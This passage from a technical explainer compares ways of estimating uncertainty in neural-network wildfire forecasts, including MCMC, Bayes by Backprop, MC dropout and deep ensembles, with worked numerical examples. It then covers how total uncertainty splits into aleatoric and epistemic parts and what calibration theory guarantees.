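Suppose only two networks are possible, and both are equally probable before training. For the conditions in cell B, where the records contain one fire in 25 similar days, the first network gives a fire probability of 4% and the second gives 8%. The likelihoods are $0.04 \times 0.96^{24} = 0.0150$ and $0.08 \times 0.92^{24} = 0.0108$, so the posterior probabilities of the two networks are 58% and 42%. Weighting the two forecasts by these probabilities gives 5.7%. Cell A has much more evidence, with 200 fires on 5,000 similar days, so if the networks disagreed in the same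 way there, the 8% network would have a posterior probability of less than one in $10^{28}$.

With all possible weights instead of two networks, the weighted average becomes an integral, the posterior predictive probability:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Here $x^*$ is the input for a new cell-day and $y^*$ is its outcome. Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network of useful size, but it is easy to estimate from $N$ sets of weights drawn at random from the posterior:

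$$\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_i)$$

If the sampled probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the average of 50 samples has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

Drawing the samples is the hard part, because $p(D)$ is an integral over every possible set of weights. The fire network used by Kondylatos and colleagues has roughly 100,000 weights, judging by the layer sizes they report. Trying only two values for each weight would mean evaluating $2^{100{,}000}$ networks.

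### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids $p(D)$ by comparing sets of weights in pairs, since $p(D)$ cancels when one posterior probability is divided by another. The algorithm starts from some weights $w$ and proposes a small random change to $w'$. It then calculates

$$r = \frac{p(D \mid w')\,p(w')}{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}.$$

If $r$ is 1 or more, the algorithm moves to $w'$. Otherwise it moves with probability $r$ and stays put with probability $1-r$. In the two-network example, the algorithm accepts every proposed move from the 8% network to the 4% network and 72% of proposed moves in the other direction. In the long run, the chain spends 58% of its steps at the 4% network, which is that network's posterior probability.

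MCMC is the reference for the other methods because a long enough chain samples the true posterior, whereas the others replace it with something simpler. It takes a great deal of computation because every comparison needs the likelihood of the whole training set, while an ordinary training step uses a small batch of records. Neighbouring steps of the chain also have similar weights, so the algorithm has to discard most of them or run for much longer. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more efficient variant, uses gradients to make longer moves. If it needed 1,000 moves of 100 gradient steps each, it would still read the training set 100,000 times, while ordinary training might read it 100 times. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025), a study of networks that predict the energies of atomic structures, describes MCMC as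 often impractical for deep networks and uses approximations that need less computation.

### Bayes by Backprop

Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, avoids sampling from the posterior by training a simple distribution $q_\theta(w)$ to approximate it. Under $q_\theta$, each weight has an independent normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Training adjusts these means and standard deviations, which together make up $\theta$, to bring $q_\theta$ as close as possible to the posterior.

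The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big] = \log p(D) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big].$$

The term $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore it and minimise the sum of the other two terms. The negative of that sum is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It is called a lower bound because a KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can never exceed $\log p(D)$, the log of the "evidence".

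Blundell and colleagues call $\mathrm{KL}[q_\theta(w)\,\|\,p(w)]$ the complexity cost. For one weight and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it equals

$$-\log\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1\big).$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, the KL divergence from the prior is 0.44 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1.93 for $\sigma = 0.1$. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.1 improves the training objective only if it raises the expected log likelihood of the training records by more than 1.49. If the records hardly constrain a weight, its distribution stays wide, and forecasts that depend on that weight vary from sample to sample. More records add terms to the log likelihood but not to the KL divergence, so the distributions narrow.

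To train the network, the algorithm needs to know how the loss changes with $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but a random draw from a bell curve has no derivative. The reparameterization trick moves the randomness into a separate variable, so that the weight becomes an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon$ for each weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
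2. Set $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. Run the network with these weights on a batch of records and calculate the loss.
4. Use backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, to find the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to each weight.
5. Adjust $\mu$ using $g$ and $\sigma$ using $g\varepsilon$, each with a correction from the complexity cost.

With $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1.2$, for example, the weight is 0.62. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of $\mu$, the gradient $g$ is positive for draws above $\mu$ and negative for draws below it. The product $g\varepsilon$ is positive in both cases, so training reduces $\sigma$. As a result, $\sigma$ becomes small for weights that the data determine precisely. In practice the algorithm trains a number $\rho$ and sets $\sigma = \log(1+e^\rho)$, which keeps $\sigma$ positive.

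Blundell and colleagues used a prior that combines a narrow and a wide bell curve, both centred on zero, so that many weights stay close to zero and a few can be large. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives default widths of 0.1 and 1.5. The designers choose these widths, which have no direct meaning for fires or weather.

A single draw of the weights gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, which Farris and colleagues cite as one reason the method converges slowly. The learning rates they selected by tuning were about 8 to 180 times smaller for Bayesian networks than for ensemble members on the same data. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Flipout, a common remedy, gives each record in a batch its own random sign changes, so the records no longer share one draw and their errors partly cancel.

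Some studies also change the balance between the two terms. Fan, Gagne and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation*, used satellite images to forecast whether a new thunderstorm would form within the next hour. For one of their Bayesian networks, they multiplied the complexity cost by 1/3 because this worked best on validation data. This gives the same optimum as counting every training record three times, so the spread is narrower than their prior and data imply.

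The trained network has twice as many parameters as a deterministic one. Each forecast requires one run per weight sample. Farris and colleagues used 20 samples, Kondylatos and colleagues 50, and Fan and colleagues 100. More samples make the average more precise without further training, but they can't correct a $q_\theta$ that approximates the true posterior poorly. A $q_\theta$ made of independent bell curves leaves out any dependence between weights.

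### Priors centred on a trained network

A prior centred on zero gives little guidance for setting 100,000 weights, and large Bayesian networks often fail to converge to a good solution. MOPED, a method from *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (2019), first trains an ordinary network, then centres each weight's prior and starting bell curve on the value found in that training. The rest of the procedure is the same as in Bayes by Backprop.

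The width of each prior is usually a fixed percentage of the weight. Fan and colleagues used 10%, so a weight of 0.5 got a prior with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a weight of 0.01 got one of 0.001. A single width for all weights would be hard to choose because the weights in a network can differ greatly in size.

The prior now comes from the same records that enter the likelihood, so the method counts the evidence twice. Blundell and colleagues note that statisticians disagree about whether such priors, known as empirical Bayes priors, are valid, and report worse results when they adjusted the prior during training. The prior quickly adapted to poor early weights and then held the network near them. MOPED avoids this by fixing the prior after the first network has finished training. But the samples stay close to that network, and Fan and colleagues suspect that this limited the skill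 of their forecasts. A narrow prior around the first network excludes a second network that, trained from a different random start, might have given quite different probabilities.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is an older technique for reducing overfitting. It switches off a random selection of the network's units in every training step, so that no unit comes to depend too much on another. Developers normally switch all units back on for forecasting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which leaves dropout on during forecasting, runs the network many times on the same input and treats each run as a sample.

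Suppose a fire network's raw score is −4 plus contributions of 1 and 0.5 from two units, and dropout switches each unit off half the time. To keep the average score unchanged, the network doubles the contribution of any unit that stays on. The four possible scores are −1, −2, −3 and −4, which correspond to fire probabilities of 27%, 12%, 4.7% and 1.8%. These probabilities average 11%. With dropout off, the score is −2.5 and the forecast is 7.6%, so MC dropout changes the forecast as well as adding a spread.

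Gal and Ghahramani linked dropout mathematically to Bayesian inference. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting a whole column of weights to zero, so random dropout defines a distribution $q$ over the weights in which each column has either its trained values or zeros. They showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the KL divergence between this $q$ and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts probabilities on functions directly.

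The method is attractive mainly because it adds no computation to training and works on existing networks that used dropout. Each forecast takes many runs, though only the layers after the first dropout need repeating. In the network of Kondylatos and colleagues, dropout comes after the large layer that reads the 45 days of weather, so that layer runs only once. Other networks have dropout throughout. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used one that took 150 milliseconds per image. Their graphics card had too little memory to do many runs in parallel, so 50 runs often took 50 times as long.

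### Deep ensembles

Designers usually set the dropout rate for MC dropout in advance. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, 2016) argued that a sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, so MC dropout with a preset rate is more naturally viewed as an average over many networks with shared weights. They proposed averaging separate networks instead.

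A deep ensemble consists of $M$ copies, or members, of a network that outputs probabilities. Each member is trained on the full data set with a proper score, such as log loss, as the training loss, and each has its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the records. The ensemble's forecast is the equally weighted average of the members' predicted probabilities. The suggested default is five members. An optional step, adversarial training, adds copies of the records altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, to make the predictions smoother.

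The random starts matter because the loss of a deep network has many minima, and training from different points tends to end in different ones. Older ensemble methods trained each member on its own random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct records, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, because deep networks perform better with more data.

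A deep ensemble has no explicit prior or posterior. Kondylatos and colleagues cite work that interprets the members as samples from different peaks of the posterior, while Farris and colleagues call the spread among members a practical but heuristic measure of uncertainty. The ensemble weights all members equally, rather than by their posterior probability as Bayes' rule would.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) note in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that training and running $M$ networks takes about $M$ times as much computation as one. The members can train at the same time on different machines. Kondylatos and colleagues trained 10 networks, and Fan and colleagues trained 100, which they also tried with dropout left on. Variants that need less computation, such as BatchEnsemble, let the members share most of their weights within one larger network.

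Tuning can add to the computation an ensemble needs. Developers usually tune settings such as the strength of the weight penalty on one network and reuse them for all members. Fredsgaard and Schmidt point out that the best single network is not necessarily the best ensemble member, because averaging cancels part of the error from mild overfitting. Tuning the penalty for the whole ensemble means training a full ensemble for every candidate value. Deciding jointly when to stop training, or fitting one temperature for all members, however, takes little extra computation.

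The table summarises the costs, with $W$ for the number of weights in a deterministic network.

| Method | Training | Parameters kept | Network runs per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | One ordinary run | $W$ | 1 |
| MCMC | Very many passes through all the data | $W$ for each sample | One for each sample |
| Bayes by Backprop | One slower run | $2W$ | 20 to 100 |
| MOPED | One ordinary run, then one Bayesian run | $2W$ | 100 in the storm study |
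| MC dropout | One ordinary run | $W$ | 50 to 100, for the layers after the first dropout |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ ordinary runs | $MW$ | $M$, from 5 to 100 |

For a fire service that trains its model once a year and issues forecasts for a large region every day, the number of runs per forecast can matter more than the computation needed for training. An ensemble of five networks needs less computation per forecast than a Bayesian network with 50 samples, although it takes longer to train than one network. But five members give a rougher estimate of the average and the spread than 50 samples do.

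### Splitting the total by variance

Whichever method supplies them, the forecaster ends up with a list of probabilities for one cell-day. Suppose five members give 2%, 2%, 10%, 4% and 2%. Their mean $\bar p$ is 4%. With 1 for a fire and 0 for none, the variance of the outcome under this forecast is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = 0.04 \times 0.96 = 0.0384.$$

This total splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

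The aleatoric part is the average of $p_m(1-p_m)$, which is the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew which member was right. Here it is 0.03744. The epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.00096, or 2.5% of the total.

The members' predictions differ by up to a factor of five, and one is above the 5% threshold at which the fire service in the earlier example would send a crew. Yet by this measure almost all the uncertainty comes from chance. If the mean is 4% and no member goes above 10%, the epistemic share of the total uncertainty cannot exceed 6.25%. This share shrinks as events get rarer. At the Mesogeos rate of about one fire in two million cell-days, five members with the same relative differences would have an epistemic share of about 0.00003%.

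A tiny epistemic share therefore doesn't show that the members agree. Comparing their standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points with their mean of 4%, or showing their range of 2% to 10%, is more informative. With five members, even that spread is a rough estimate. Dividing the sum of squares by $M$ understates the variance in the population of networks from which the members come. Dividing by $M-1$, as Farris and colleagues do, gives 0.0012 instead of 0.00096.

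The same split applies to forecasts of wind speed or temperature when each member predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The total variance is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the variance of the $\mu_m$. If two members forecast gusts of 20 and 30 metres per second, each with a standard deviation of 5, both terms are 25 and the combined standard deviation is about 7.1.

Kendall and Gal used this version to check whether the two parts behave as intended. They trained networks to estimate distances in photographs, using a quarter, half and all of a set of 400 images. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When the network trained on all 400 images was tested on indoor photographs unlike those images, its epistemic variance rose to 4.87, while its aleatoric variance was 0.46.

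### Splitting the total by entropy

Other studies measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no event is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

It is zero when the outcome is certain and largest at 50%. It also equals the expected log loss of a forecaster who states the true probability. The total is the entropy of the average forecast, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members, and the epistemic part is the difference:

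$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \Big[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)\Big]$$

Fredsgaard and Schmidt use the difference to measure an ensemble's diversity and note that it equals the average KL divergence from the members to their mean. It is also how much an observer would learn, on average, about which member is right by seeing the outcome.

For the five members, the total entropy is 0.168 and the average entropy is 0.157. The difference, 0.0105, is the epistemic part. It makes up 6.3% of the total, two and a half times the epistemic share by variance. The gap between the two shares widens for rarer events because entropy, like log loss, depends on ratios between small probabilities. At the Mesogeos rate, the same relative differences between members give an epistemic share of about 1.6% by entropy, about 50,000 times the share by variance. Two studies with identical forecasts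 could therefore report very different epistemic shares, so comparing them requires knowing which formula each one used.

Only the disagreement between members adds information beyond the average probability. The total adds none in either version, because $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ and $H(\bar p)$ both depend only on that average. Both also rise with it below 50%, so in a region where every forecast is under 50%, a map of total uncertainty would rank the cells exactly as the fire probability map does.

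### Noisy logits

Kondylatos and colleagues calculate aleatoric uncertainty differently, using their network that adds random noise to its raw scores, or logits. Kendall and Gal introduced this method, and Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020) gave it a firmer basis in *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*.

Collier and colleagues imagine that each class, such as "fire" and "no fire", has a score made up of a fixed part $f_c$ and random noise, and that the class with the higher score becomes the label. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape, with the same spread for every class and record, the chance that a class wins is

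$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}.$$

This is the softmax, the formula that ordinary classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities, so using an ordinary classifier implicitly treats the labels as noisy. The extended method lets the amount of noise vary with the input, for example so that labels can be treated as less certain in some landscapes than in others.

The network therefore outputs a spread $\sigma_c$ along with each $f_c$. For every noise sample $s$, it draws $\varepsilon_c^s$ from a standard bell curve and calculates

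$$p_c^s = \frac{\exp\big((f_c + \sigma_c\varepsilon_c^s)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((f_k + \sigma_k\varepsilon_k^s)/\tau\big)}.$$

The forecast is the average of $p_c^s$ over the samples. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the formula concentrates probability on one class. As $\tau$ approaches zero, each $p_c^s$ approaches 0 or 1, as in the process Collier and colleagues set out to model, but the gradients become too noisy for training. A larger $\tau$ makes training smoother but the approximation cruder. Kendall and Gal's version is the case $\tau = 1$.

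Sampling the noise costs almost nothing, because it happens after the network has produced its scores. To add epistemic uncertainty, Kondylatos and colleagues put this sampling inside a second loop:

1. Draw a set of weights $w_i$ from the approximate posterior, or take the next ensemble member.
2. Run the network once to get $f_c$ and $\sigma_c$ for the cell-day.
3. Draw 1,000 noise samples, calculate a fire probability from each, and record the mean and variance of these probabilities.
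4. Repeat for all 50 sets of weights, or all 10 ensemble members.

The forecast is the average of all the probabilities (50,000 for the Bayesian versions). The reported epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the 50 means, and the reported aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the 50 variances. Their sum equals the variance of all 50,000 probabilities, which Kondylatos and colleagues report as total uncertainty. The same scheme works with other combinations. For example, *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021) pairs deep ensembles with noise that is correlated between classes, so similar-looking classes can share label errors.

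### Two meanings of "aleatoric"

The aleatoric uncertainty from this loop measures how much the predicted probability varies when noise is added to the logits. It differs from $p(1-p)$, the variance of whether a fire occurs. For example, if a network predicts exactly 50% for a fair coin toss and adds no noise to the logits, its reported aleatoric uncertainty is zero, even though no yes-or-no event is less predictable.

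The two are related by an exact formula. Writing $p^{i,s}$ for the fire probability from weight set $i$ and noise sample $s$, and $\bar p$ for the average of them all,

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p^{i,s}(1-p^{i,s})}_{\text{chance given the probability}} + \underbrace{\text{variance from noise}}_{\text{reported aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{variance from weights}}_{\text{reported epistemic}}.$$

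Suppose the logit noise moves each of the five members up or down by half its value, with equal chances. A member at 2% then gives 1% or 3%, and the member at 10% gives 5% or 15%. The three parts are:

| Part of the variance | Value | Share of 0.0384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance given the probability | 0.0368 | 95.8% |
| Variance from logit noise | 0.00064 | 1.7% |
| Variance between members | 0.00096 | 2.5% |

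The double loop includes only the last two rows, so its "total uncertainty" is 0.0016 and the epistemic share is 60%. Including the event's own variance lowers that share to 2.5%, though the forecasts are the same.

Kondylatos and colleagues conclude that aleatoric uncertainty outweighs epistemic uncertainty in their fire forecasts. They compare the effect of logit noise with the effect of changing the weights. Counting the randomness of fire outbreaks as well would increase the aleatoric share, so their conclusion holds under either definition of aleatoric uncertainty. However, their aleatoric figure would greatly underestimate that randomness if it were taken as a measure of it.

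The reported aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the temperature $\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, every $p^{i,s}$ becomes 0 or 1, so the "chance given the probability" part vanishes and the noise variance takes its place. At higher temperatures, the noise affects the probabilities less and the reported aleatoric uncertainty shrinks. Collier and colleagues got their best results at temperatures of 3 and 10 on two image datasets with artificially corrupted labels. Kondylatos and colleagues tuned the temperature on the deterministic network and used the resulting value, 0.2, for all the others.

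## What theory guarantees and what it does not

The size of a reported uncertainty can depend on settings such as the temperature, but two theorems hold whatever the settings. A Bayesian forecaster expects its own forecasts to be calibrated, and an average of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts score on average. Neither theorem implies that a particular network's fire probabilities are right.

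### A Bayesian forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, imagined a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day and then learns whether it rained. All the forecasts come from one joint probability distribution, $\Pi$, over every possible sequence of weather, and the forecaster updates it each day with the latest outcome. Now choose any set of days to check, provided that the decision to include a day uses only information available before that day's outcome. Let $p_k$ be the share of the first $k$ chosen days on which it rained, and $\pi_k$ the average forecast for them. Dawid proved that, as the set grows without limit,

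$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1 under } \Pi.$$

The ordinary calibration check uses all days with forecasts near 10%. A stricter check uses only those that follow a dry week, and the forecaster expects to pass both. Under $\Pi$, each outcome minus its forecast has mean zero given everything that came before, so the errors average out to zero in the long run.

The theorem's guarantee holds under $\Pi$, so it describes what the forecaster believes, and the forecaster has to go on believing it whatever happens. Suppose the temperature exceeds the forecaster's median on 80% of days, year after year. Under $\Pi$ these were independent events with probability one half, so the forecaster can only attribute the record to chance. Dawid concluded that anyone who corrects such day-by-day forecasts after studying their calibration record is incoherent, meaning that they break the rules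 of probability that define $\Pi$. Forecasters routinely make such corrections, and they are right to, because doing so allows for the possibility that the model is wrong.

Oakes (1985) showed that for any forecasting rule, the weather could behave in a way that makes the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, it could rain 60% of the time when the rule gives a 10% chance. Real weather does not react to forecasts this way, but the result means that no rule can be guaranteed to be calibrated whatever the weather does. Dawid showed that Bayesian forecasts do become calibrated if the model includes the true process and the prior does not exclude it.

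In Dawid's example of a model that leaves out the true process, a forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain. With a uniform prior, the forecast after $r$ rainy days out of $n$ is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose it rains on 30% of days overall, but on 60% of days that follow a rainy day and 17% of days that follow a dry one. The forecasts settle at 30%, so they pass the ordinary calibration check but fail a check restricted to days that follow a rainy day.

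A further problem is that a service typically trains a fire network once and then uses it for a whole season. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviewed theorems on forecasters who do not learn the outcomes as they go. Such a forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if it regards them as independent. Under a Bayesian network the events are not independent, because the forecasts all depend on the same uncertain weights. In the earlier example, two possible networks predicted 4% and 8%, and the averaged forecast was 5.7%. If one of the two is right, fires will follow either 4% or 8% of those forecasts over the season, so the Bayesian forecaster knows in advance that the frequency will not be 5.7%.

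### What the guarantee rests on

If developers knew the true prior, the averaged forecast would be calibrated over the worlds that the prior describes. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *JUCAL* that the prior is often unknown or wrong in practice, so Bayesian networks have no guarantee of calibration.

The likelihood matters just as much. The version in the last section multiplies the probabilities of all cell-days, which treats them as independent given the inputs. But neighbouring cells in the same heatwave share influences that the inputs leave out, such as a holiday weekend that fills the forests with visitors. If 100 such cell-days carry only as much information as 10 independent ones, the posterior will be about three times too narrow.

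More data does not help when the model cannot represent the truth. Johnson and colleagues trained several methods on a large sample in which the true probability varied quickly over part of the input range. In that part, an ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier both had low estimated uncertainty, although their probabilities were wrong.

Approximating the posterior adds further errors. Suppose the records constrain the sum of two weights tightly and their difference only loosely, so that under the true posterior each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them is −0.9. Bayes by Backprop looks for the closest pair of independent Gaussians, which have standard deviations of only $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} = 0.44$. For a forecast equal to the difference between the weights, this gives a standard deviation of 0.62 instead of 1.95. The approximation therefore reports about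 a third of the true spread in the direction that the records constrain least.

### Why averaging helps the score

The guarantee for averages needs no prior. It follows from Jensen's inequality: for a function that curves upwards, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. The squared error and the log loss both curve upwards in the forecast probability. For the Brier score, the gain has an exact size:

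$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the members' forecasts, which Fredsgaard and Schmidt call the ambiguity. For the five members from the last section, with forecasts of 2%, 2%, 10%, 4% and 2%, it is 0.00096 whether or not the cell burns. But the gain in log loss from averaging the forecasts depends on the outcome. If the cell burns, the 4% average forecast has a log loss of 3.22, while the members' mean log loss is 3.45. If it does not burn, the average forecast has a log loss of 0.0408, while the members' mean is 0.0414.

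This comparison is with the average member, so the best member can still score better than the ensemble. If the true probability is 2%, the three members that predict 2% have a better expected score than the average of 4%. Averaging also does not remove errors that all members share. If all members train on the same undersampled records and therefore give probabilities ten times too high, their average is also ten times too high.

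### When averaging makes forecasts underconfident

Averaging the forecasts of calibrated networks can produce a miscalibrated forecast. Suppose half of all days are windy and, independently, half are dry. Network A uses only wind, and network B uses only dryness.

| Day | True fire probability | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and windy | 9% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Dry and calm | 5% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
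| Wet and windy | 5% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| Wet and calm | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Both networks are calibrated. Fires follow 7% of A's 7% forecasts because windy days are an equal mix of days with a 9% chance of fire and days with a 5% chance, and the same reasoning applies to B. But when the average of the two forecasts is 7%, fires follow 9% of the time, and when it is 3%, they follow 1% of the time. The averaged forecast is underconfident because it stays too close to the overall rate of 5%.

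This happens whenever calibrated members disagree. The slope of the best straight line through outcomes plotted against averaged forecasts is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{Var}(p_m)}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)},$$

where the variances run over days. Averaging reduces variance, so the slope is above 1 unless all the members agree. In the table it is 2.

Members of a deep ensemble see the same inputs, so their differences are usually smaller than this. They also tend to start out overconfident, and averaging reduces that overconfidence. If developers calibrate each member before averaging, however, the averaging acts as a second correction and can make the ensemble underconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite earlier work that found this effect and recommended taking the whole ensemble into account when calibrating.

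Fitting one temperature to the averaged forecast solves part of the problem. Heiss and colleagues point out that an ensemble can be underconfident close to its training data and overconfident far from it, while a single temperature can only raise or lower confidence everywhere. Their method fits two numbers on held-out data. One rescales every member's raw scores, and the other scales how far each member's scores lie from the ensemble mean. On text classification tasks, this cut the log loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods, and an ensemble of five calibrated this way sometimes did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. It is unclear whether two numbers can be fitted as reliably with a few hundred fires.

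### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

If the members of a deep ensemble were samples from a posterior, their spread would have the Bayesian guarantee, under the same conditions. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging well because their members come from several minima of the loss, while many explicitly Bayesian methods explore only one. D'Angelo and Fortuin objected in 2021 that ordinary ensemble training does not make the members follow the posterior, and added a training term that pushes the members apart to make them follow it. In 2023, Wild and colleagues described ensembles and explicitly Bayesian methods as versions of one optimization over probability distributions.

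A linear model shows what is at stake. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, takes a model with more weights than records and trains it from random starting weights with standard deviation $\alpha$. Training changes the weights only in directions that the records constrain. In all other directions the weights stay where they started. If $u(x)$ is the part of a new input $x$ that lies in those other directions, then

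$$\text{ensemble variance} = \alpha^2\,\lVert u(x)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Bayesian variance} = \tau^2\,\lVert u(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the prior. The ensemble correctly shows which inputs are more uncertain than others. The size of its uncertainty, though, depends on $\alpha$, which developers choose to make training run smoothly. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the ensemble reports 1% of the Bayesian variance. Earlier work, which Young cites, showed that members become true posterior samples if their starting weights come from the prior and training is anchored to them, but ordinary ensembles skip this step.

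Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question even the pattern of an ensemble's variance. They study random feature models, which are networks with one fixed random layer and one trained layer, with more features than records. They prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The variance among members therefore measures how much a member's forecast would tend to change if its network were infinitely wide. This variance matches a Bayesian variance only when the features follow a Gaussian distribution, and the two differed considerably with the features that ordinary networks use.

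The theorem covers regression with little or no penalty on large weights, so it does not strictly apply to a fire classifier. But Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary three-layer networks on house prices and found that ensembles and single networks with the same total number of weights had nearly the same error. This is consistent with Jensen's inequality, because a bigger network can also beat the average member. A hazard study should therefore compare ten networks of 100,000 weights each with one network of a million before attributing any improvement to ensembling.

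### Why epistemic uncertainty is hard to check

Whatever the members' spread represents, a single outcome is poor evidence about it. Compare again a forecaster who is sure of 5% with one who puts 90% confidence on 1% and 10% on 41%. Let $L(Q, y)$ be any loss that compares a reported belief $Q$ with the outcome $y$. Both forecasters expect a loss of

$$0.95\,L(Q,0) + 0.05\,L(Q,1).$$

Because the expression is the same for both, any report that is best for one is also best for the other. No loss can therefore make honest reporting the unique best choice for each of them.

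Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, also conclude, for classification and regression more generally, that there seems to be no strictly proper score for beliefs about probabilities. They explain that scoring such a belief properly would require observing the true probability, but only outcomes can be observed.

Some developers have nevertheless trained single networks to output a distribution over probabilities, often by minimising the ordinary loss averaged over that distribution. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), uses Jensen's inequality to show that the network can always lower this loss by putting all its confidence on the average probability. In the earlier example, the loss is therefore lowest when the network reports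 complete certainty that the probability is 4% for both cells, even though A has 5,000 similar days and B has only 25.

Developers can add a penalty for narrow distributions, but the strength of the penalty then largely determines the network's uncertainty estimates. The complexity cost in Bayes by Backprop includes such a penalty, which depends explicitly on the prior. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, and that the result will always depend partly on the prior.

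Pairs of independent outcomes for the same conditions could distinguish the two forecasters. The forecaster who is sure of 5% expects two fires 0.25% of the time, while the other expects them 1.69% of the time. The difference of 1.44 percentage points is the variance of the second forecaster's belief. Johnson and colleagues prove more generally that a model with calibrated forecasts for pairs also has the right epistemic variance. Real hillsides don't provide such pairs, but repeated runs of a simulator, like those of Yu and colleagues, could be used to check a network's epistemic uncertainty about simulated fires.

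Real records allow a weaker check. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes a later theorem of Dawid's about forecasters who are calibrated on every subset of the data that a computer program could pick out. With unlimited data, two such forecasters must agree almost everywhere. If two networks keep disagreeing, at least one is miscalibrated on some identifiable group of days, and the natural place to look is the days on which they disagree. If one network gives 4% and the other 8% on the same 10,000 cell-days, about 400 fires would favour the first and about 800 the second. For the hottest days on record, where disagreement matters most, there may be only a few cases.

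### The dispute over the split

Some researchers think that the difficulty lies in the concepts. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are each used for several different quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data and the average entropy of the members' forecasts, which need not be equal. In the entropy split, "epistemic" uncertainty is a number computed from the current model, while in most definitions it is the uncertainty that more data would remove. The first is only an estimate of the second, and in simulations simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, it could be badly wrong when there were few data. Other experiments that they cite found that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are entangled with each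 other.

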